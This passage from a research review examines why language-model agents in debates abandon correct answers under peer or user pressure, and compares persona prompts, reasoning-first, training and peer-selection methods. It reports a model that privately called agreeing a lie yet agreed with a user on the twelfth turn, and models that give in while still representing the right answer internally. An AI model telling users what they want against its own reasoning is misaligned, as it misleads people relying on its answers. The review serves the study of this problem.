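| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 1.10 | 4.02 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 1.75 |

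In the debate task, the "You" prompt made seven of the eleven models give in sooner than the plain prompt did, while the "Andrew" prompt made eight hold out longer. In the false-belief task, "You" helped nine models and "Andrew" only five. The debate result may arise because the task rewards a model for keeping the side the researchers assigned it, and a model told to think for itself has no particular reason to do so.

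The false-belief task is closer to capitulation because the model has a correct answer to defend. On this task, the independence prompt increased the average time the eleven models held out from 2.43 turns to 2.58. If an independence persona does no more than this against peers, it delays capitulation by a fraction of a round. The comparison is loose because the pressure came from a user rather than a group of peers, and because models were often wrong from the first turn, in which case being firmer doesn't help.

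### Agents that give in without forgetting

A model that has given in after many rounds may still have what it needs to answer correctly. Some evidence comes from the reasoning that certain models write before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro said for eleven turns that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, not their weight. On the twelfth, it agreed with the user, although in its reasoning it had described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction that never appeared in the reply.

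*Silent Dissent* (October 2026) looks for the same thing in models' internal states, using facts that take two steps to work out. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to get from the building to Spain, then to Madrid. No one in the conversation mentions Spain, which the paper calls the bridge, so if it shows up in the model's internal states, the model must have worked it out.

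Four small and medium-sized open models first answered such questions alone, and the researchers kept only the questions the models got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and each model answered again. Just before each model wrote its second answer, the researchers checked whether its internal state still contained the original bridge.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. Only the last layer's numbers determine the next word. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to the numbers from an earlier layer, as if the model had to speak at that point. The newer Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to those numbers. If $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last state into a score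 for every word, the two methods compute

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

where $J_\ell$ is the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the last layer. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, which shows the words the model is inclined to use later even if it never writes them. The researchers counted how often the bridge ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 entries, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated bridge. A score of 0 means that the original bridge was no more visible than an unrelated one.

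The study also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. One version replaced that answer with the words "(answer submitted)", and in another the model answered for the first time after hearing from its peers.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Gave in, no earlier answer | Bridge score, answer visible | Bridge score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
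| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The bridge scores cover only agents that gave in. Even with its earlier answer hidden, every model still represented the bridge, Spain, while it answered Rome. It can't have copied Spain from the hidden answer, so it must have worked it out again from the question.

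The two Qwen models could also still use the original bridge. When the researchers pushed the models' internal states towards it, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its first answer in 41% of cases and Qwen3.6-27B in 19%, compared with 8% and 9% when pushed towards an unrelated bridge. The same push had no effect on Gemma or Llama. These results don't prove that the agents privately believed their first answer. A low score doesn't prove that they had abandoned it either, because the score also fell sharply when a coordinator told agents which answer to state.

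The bridge weakened over further rounds but did not disappear. Over three rounds with Qwen3.5-4B, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.54 among the 49 agents that gave in every time, so an instruction to stand firm could still draw on the bridge in the third round. But when copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on these internal readings was no more accurate than a vote on the stated answers in the first round. The group would therefore not have done better if its agents had always followed their internal state.

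The free debates also produced a failure other than capitulation. The accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's majority answers fell from 78% after the first round of discussion to 30% after the second. Of the 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and only two adopted a peer's answer. The researchers could not explain this. An independence persona targets capitulation, so there is no reason to expect it to prevent a collapse like this.

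### Defending an answer the agent can't see

When Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer was hidden from it, its rate of giving in rose from 8% to 89%, a far larger change than any persona produced in the studies above. The experiment included no persona prompt, but the result matters for prompts that tell an agent to defend its answer. If the program doesn't copy that answer into the next prompt, the agent has nothing specific to defend and must work the answer out again while reading its peers' answers.

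In Hussain and Nielbo's scripted experiment, the prompt contains the question and the peers' answers but not the model's own first answer. Yet their Anchored Reconsideration prompt tells the model "Do not change your answer", which refers to something the model can't see. That may be one reason it did no better than the other prompts. The independence persona avoids this problem because it tells the model to rely on its own knowledge, not on an earlier statement.

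In a standard live debate, each agent does see its earlier answers, so the scripted results may not carry over. For a model like Qwen3.5-4B, seeing its earlier answer prevents most capitulation by itself, which leaves little for a persona to prevent. Llama-3.1-8B gave in more often when it could see its answer, so showing the answer doesn't always help. The test used only questions the model had first answered correctly, so it can't show whether seeing an earlier answer also makes a model more likely to keep a wrong one.

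In long-running systems, a conversation can outgrow the space a model has for its prompt. The program then usually replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. The persona typically survives because it sits in the system prompt, but the summary may leave out the agent's first answer and the reasons for it. The agent could then still have an instruction to stand firm but no record of what it was defending. *ContextEcho* reports that compaction also doesn't reliably undo drift from the default character.

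## What works better than a persona prompt?

Methods that give an agent new evidence about the question work better than a persona prompt, which changes only how much weight the agent gives its peers. The clearest example is having the agent work out the answer step by step. Training the agent and controlling which peers it reads have also given good results, but both require more resources. Any alternative should be judged by whether it raises resistance without lowering receptivity.

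### Asking the model to check its answer

The simplest alternative to a persona prompt is a follow-up prompt. In BenchForm, Weng and colleagues let the model answer after its six scripted peers, then asked it to re-evaluate that answer from its own knowledge and to agree with others "only if their reasoning aligns with sound evidence". BenchForm's peers give no reasoning, so a model that followed this instruction literally would have no grounds to agree with them.

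The double-check beat the persona in the three models for which Weng and colleagues give full figures:

| Model | Correct answers lost under Trust | Correct answers lost under Doubt | Independence rate, double-check | Independence rate, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 44.4% → 22.8% | 69.9% → 35.2% | 68.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% → 11.0% | 26.6% → 11.6% | 84.6% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 32.8% → 18.2% | 40.4% → 16.2% | 73.5% | 70.9% |

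The 68.5% for Llama3-70B, up from 28.6% by default, can't be quite right, because a model that loses 35.2% of its correct answers under Doubt can keep at most 64.8% under both protocols. The gain is still much larger than the gain from the persona prompt.

The double-check affected two other models differently. Qwen2-72B lost more correct answers under Trust, 45.0% instead of 30.5%, because it tended to drop its first answer when it reflected and side with the majority. Llama3.1-405B improved under Doubt but gave in more often under Wrong Guidance and Trust. It also accepted more correct answers from its peers, so the double-check made it more likely to follow them whether they were right or wrong.

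The double-check also fails on receptivity, because GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2-72B all corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the group was right. Hussain and Nielbo's one-message version produced the largest gain in resistance of any prompt on MMLU, but also the largest loss of receptivity. In KAIROS, asking models to reflect made Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy more robust to peer influence but made the Llama models' accuracy much less robust.

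### Working out the answer first

Hussain and Nielbo also tested an instruction to work through the question step by step before deciding. The peers were the same as for their other prompts, but the model could now write up to 2,048 tokens before answering.

Across MMLU, resistance rose by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, but neither gain was statistically clear. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the persona did. The balance was worse for reasoning on GPQA, where it raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.0, compared with 8.0 and 10.8 for the persona.

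The MMLU average obscures a difference between two kinds of subject. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the 57 subjects by whether a person could typically derive the answer from the question and general principles. They put mathematics, formal logic and accounting in the derivable group, and anatomy, law and world religions in the recall group.

| MMLU subjects | Resistance, immediate answer | Resistance, reasoning first | Receptivity, immediate answer | Receptivity, reasoning first |
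|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 derivable | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| 37 recall | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

On derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. No other intervention in the study raised both, and a method that raises both has no break-even point. The interval for receptivity is wide, though, from +0.4 to +19.2. The models got 66.0% of these questions right on their own, so if their peers always contradicted them, reasoning would raise their accuracy by about 8 points.

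Hussain and Nielbo defined the groups after seeing that reasoning helped on some datasets and not on others, which makes the result easier to doubt. They gave the written criterion to a rater who knew nothing else about the study, and the rater sorted all 57 subjects the same way except astronomy. The difference also appeared in each half of the subjects separately. Both checks reuse the same models and questions, so the result still needs a test on new ones. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, because the derivable subjects were harder for these models.

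### Why a derivation is evidence and a persona is not

In the threshold model that explains the frontier, an agent switches to its peers' answer when its confidence $k$ in its own answer is below a threshold. Write that threshold as $w\,m$, where $m$ is the strength of the peers' agreement and $w$ is the weight the agent gives to peers. A persona lowers $w$ for right and wrong peers alike. A derivation adds a term $e$, which is positive if the agent's working leads to the peers' answer and negative if it leads back to the agent's own, so the agent now switches when

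$$w\,m + e > k$$

If the agent's working is usually right, $e$ is mostly negative when the peers are wrong and mostly positive when they are right, so it prevents bad switches and encourages good ones. If the working is usually wrong, it gives the agent a new reason to reject peers who are right. That would explain the GPQA results, where the models averaged only 36.9% alone and reasoning lowered their receptivity by 10 points.

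A model has to derive its answer from the question, not from its peers' answers. In this experiment the peers' answers were already in the prompt when the model began to reason, and Hussain and Nielbo cite earlier work showing that a suggested answer can steer a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. They recommend that agents finish the derivation before they see any peer's answer, at least for arithmetic, executable code and formal proofs. A standard debate already starts with a round of independent answers, so a developer can follow this advice by asking for full working in that round and keeping it in later prompts.

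Many newer models reason before answering by default. Hussain and Nielbo turned this off wherever they could, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b always reasons. When four peers gave wrong answers, it abandoned 5.1% of its correct answers on MMLU and 21.7% on GPQA, far below the averages of 22.8% and 54.8%. It still abandoned 57.6% on SimpleQA, where reasoning can't derive the answers. One model is weak evidence, and a few models that answered without reasoning first resisted even better, but a persona prompt probably helps less when a model already reasons.

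For questions of recall, Hussain and Nielbo predict that a search or another tool will help models resist capitulation where reasoning can't, because the result doesn't depend on the model completing a derivation. They haven't tested this, and SimpleQA would be a good place to try, since the models gave in most often there. The prediction assumes that the tool is usually right and that its errors differ from the peers'. A search that returns the same page that misled the peers would make things worse. Timing matters too, since an execution check run after a debate changed no panel's majority in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*.

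A peer can also supply evidence. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) found that one peer who argues correctly protects a model against differently framed attacks, while defences written into the prompt don't carry over from one framing to another. It also found capitulation in base models from four families, before any training on human feedback, so such training can't be the only cause. The paper recommends building structured dissent into the system, but leaves open whether this works in deployed systems. Somebody would still have to find a peer who is right, which is also the difficulty with appointing an ally.

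### Training the agent

Song and colleagues trained their five KAIROS models on 10,000 questions from different sources than the test. They used two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples that contained the peers' answers, the quiz history and a template response with the correct answer. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above their average more likely. In the most accurate version, the model reasoned freely, the score depended only on the final answer, and the training questions included peers.

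| Method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.0% | 51.2% | 3.8 points |
| Independence persona | 59.9% | 52.4% | 7.5 points |
| Best reinforcement learning | 65.6% | 60.7% | 4.9 points |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy with peers present by 9.5 points, compared with just over one point for the persona prompt, and kept most of the robustness that the persona lost. The trained models' accuracy still drops slightly more than the untrained models' does, so Song and colleagues conclude that training improves accuracy but reduces robustness somewhat.

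The two kinds of training had opposite effects on resistance. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it by about 16 points and raised receptivity by about 7. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned to copy their peers. When peers offered the right answer, Llama3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its mistakes, up from 44.1%, and when peers repeated Qwen2.5-7B's correct answer, it kept that answer every time. But when peers pushed a plausible wrong answer, fine-tuned models could do worse than untrained ones.

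Reinforcement learning kept resistance within about a percentage point of the untrained model's level and still improved receptivity. In the hardest condition, where previously agreeable peers gave Qwen2.5-14B the most tempting wrong option, resistance rose from 54.0% to 57.7% and receptivity from 13.9% to 16.7%. This passes the test by a small margin.

Much of the gain may have little to do with peers. The trained models reasoned before answering, while the standard quiz prompt asks only for an answer. Their accuracy when answering alone rose by 10.6 points, more than their accuracy with peers did. Robustness was worse without peers in the training data, but the effect of peers depended on model size. Models with 3 billion parameters became about 4% less robust, and larger ones became about 4% more robust. Song and colleagues also tried rewarding models for staging an internal debate between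 contrasting voices, but this improved neither accuracy nor robustness.

### Choosing which peers an agent reads

Another approach leaves the agent alone and changes what reaches its prompt. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, present a system called DEAR that decides before each round which agents will read which others. The language models stay unchanged, and DEAR trains only two small networks that control the debate. With three agents, a round works as follows:

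1. Each agent writes its reasoning, a short conclusion and an answer.
2. A text encoder turns the reasoning and conclusions into vectors, and the program scores how similar each pair of agents is, from 0 to 1.
3. For each agent, the program converts these scores into a degree of belief in each peer and a degree of uncertainty. If $e_{ij}$ is the similarity of agents $i$ and $j$, $E_i$ is the sum of agent $i$'s scores and $V$ is the number of agents, the belief is $e_{ij}/(E_i+V)$ and the uncertainty is $V/(E_i+V)$.
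4. The selection network reads these numbers and decides, for every agent and every peer, whether the agent will see that peer's response in the next round.
5. The program combines the beliefs of each agent and its chosen peers. The behavior network uses the result to set how randomly the agent samples its words.

After the last round the agents vote, and in training both networks receive a reward if the group's answer is correct. During a debate, the networks' only input is which agents resemble each other, not which answer is right, so they must have learned which patterns of resemblance tend to go with a wrong majority.

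In one debate, three agents had to infer the number of loops in a physics diagram from a formula containing $1/(4\pi)^6$. Each loop contributes a factor of $1/(4\pi)^2$, so the answer is three. One agent said three and the other two said six. DEAR hid the other agents' responses from the correct agent. It made the two wrong agents sample more randomly while reading each other's responses and the correct agent's. One of them rechecked the formula and switched to three, and the other switched in the next round.

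Wu and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in live debates. Their harmful conformity rate is the share of correct minority answers that change to a wrong majority's answer by the next round, and their beneficial correction rate is the share of wrong minority answers that change to a correct majority's answer. These resemble the conformity rate and receptivity but cover only agents that start in the minority. The table compares DEAR with ordinary debate among copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

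| Question set | Harmful conformity, ordinary debate | Harmful conformity, DEAR | Beneficial correction, ordinary debate | Beneficial correction, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

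DEAR reduced harmful conformity and increased beneficial corrections on all four sets. CortexDebate, an earlier system that chooses peers by their stated confidence, also reduced harmful conformity on all four, but it led to fewer beneficial corrections on MATH-500 and TruthfulQA. With DEAR, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.0% on MATH-500 and from 68.8% to 80.8% on TruthfulQA, and the mathematics debates used about a third of the tokens.

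The rates are probably based on few cases. Ordinary debate ended with a wrong answer on only about 26 of the 400 GSM8K questions, so correct minorities must rarely have faced wrong majorities. But the accuracy gains also appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and they are too widespread to be luck.

DEAR needs training questions with known answers and about four hours on one graphics card. It also works less well outside its training domain. With GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, DEAR reached 83.5% when its networks were trained on question answering and 76.0% when they were trained on mathematics. Ordinary debate reached 72.0%.

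Personas contributed little by comparison in the same study. Every agent in the main experiments had one, such as a "rigorous formalist" or a "careful reader", but these describe styles of reasoning and don't mention independence. In ordinary debate on a difficult subset of GPQA, personas raised accuracy from 40.0% to 40.7%, while replacing the three copies of Qwen3-8B with three different models raised it to 57.3%. Some of that larger gain may come from the other models being better at the questions.

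### Overruling the vote

A developer can also correct the vote after the debate instead of trying to change how agents respond to disagreement. *Minority Sentinel* does this for three agents from different companies, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of debate, 686 of 1,754 questions ended in a two-to-one split, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them.

The system extracts 22 features from the debate log. Ten describe behavior, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. Four describe the votes, and eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, made without the answer key. A classifier built from many small decision trees then estimates the probability that the minority is right. The system overturns the vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold, chosen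 separately for each question set so that at least 95% of correct majority votes are kept.

The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o judged the debates directly, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The classifier succeeded because it was cautious, but it recovered less than a quarter of the correct minorities, mostly on mathematics and science questions. The threshold for each set was chosen using the same predictions that produced the 1.7-point gain, which inflates that figure. With one fixed threshold for all the sets, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

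Personas that make agents more persistent could undermine a system like this, because an agent's refusal to change its answer is informative only if agents usually change when they are wrong. The GPT-4o-mini agent had a "Rigorous Auditor" persona that emphasised resistance to conformity, and it was the minority in six of the nine wrong reversals, but nine cases are too few to show that the persona was the cause.

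### Rewriting the question and penalising agreement

In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) rewrite the prompt during a debate when most agents repeat their answers without reaching agreement, when agents swap answers, or when an agent copies a peer's answer with a nearly identical explanation. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for this task reads the discussion and restates the question with added guidance.

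Pitre and colleagues report higher accuracy than ordinary debate on six question sets. Yao and colleagues object that the approach treats yielding only as a fault, although agents sometimes need to yield to adopt a correct answer. The objection is only partly fair, because the system also intervenes when agents are too stubborn. A bigger concern is that the rewriter may solve the question itself, since it learned from prompts that GPT-4o wrote while it could see the correct answer. In one example, the original question asks whether putting metal pieces into a washing machine is ethical. The rewritten question tells agents to consider damage, carelessness and negligence, which strongly hints at the expected answer, "unethical". Some of any gain may therefore come from such hints, and the agents may be no better at judging their peers.

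*Recovering Agentic Sovereignty* (2026) presents a method that needs no training. As the model writes, the method penalises words that the group's consensus favours, and it is meant to leave the model's own reasoning untouched. The paper measures accuracy and how often models go along with a misleading group. Neither measure shows whether the penalty also blocks a correct consensus, so the method could have the same flaw as a persona.

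Sometimes it is better to skip the discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) concludes that agents correcting their own work in isolation do better than identical agents in an unguided debate. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents reconsidering alone improved the majority vote as much as a full debate did. *The Cost of Consensus* describes three ways debate fails: agents conform to their peers, the added text disrupts their reasoning, or the voting step loses a right answer. A persona addresses only conformity.

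### When a persona is still a reasonable choice

A persona makes most sense when the developer has good reason to think the peers are unreliable, for example because outsiders control some of the agents or the peers are much weaker models. Corrections from such peers are rare, so losing some of them does little harm. If the developer knows which peers are unreliable, naming them in the prompt or leaving out their messages should work better than telling the agent to doubt everyone. Shapira and colleagues found that models do use information about a source's past accuracy when given it.

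A persona prompt can also help when the model already knows a subject well, the answers are facts it can't derive, and the system has no search tool. On MMLU's recall subjects, the models averaged 79.2% alone, and reasoning barely improved their scores. If the persona's average effect on MMLU applies to these subjects, it would raise accuracy by about 1.6 points when unanimous peers always contradict the agent. It would still lower accuracy in an ordinary group whose members are usually right.

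The persona's main advantage is that it takes little compute and no training. Hussain and Nielbo's version adds 26 words to the prompt, while reasoning can add 2,048 tokens to every answer and DEAR needs labelled questions and training. Hussain and Nielbo tested their prompts one at a time, so their results don't show whether a persona adds anything once an agent reasons first. A developer can test this by running the same questions on a reasoning agent with and without the persona, with some peers right and some wrong.
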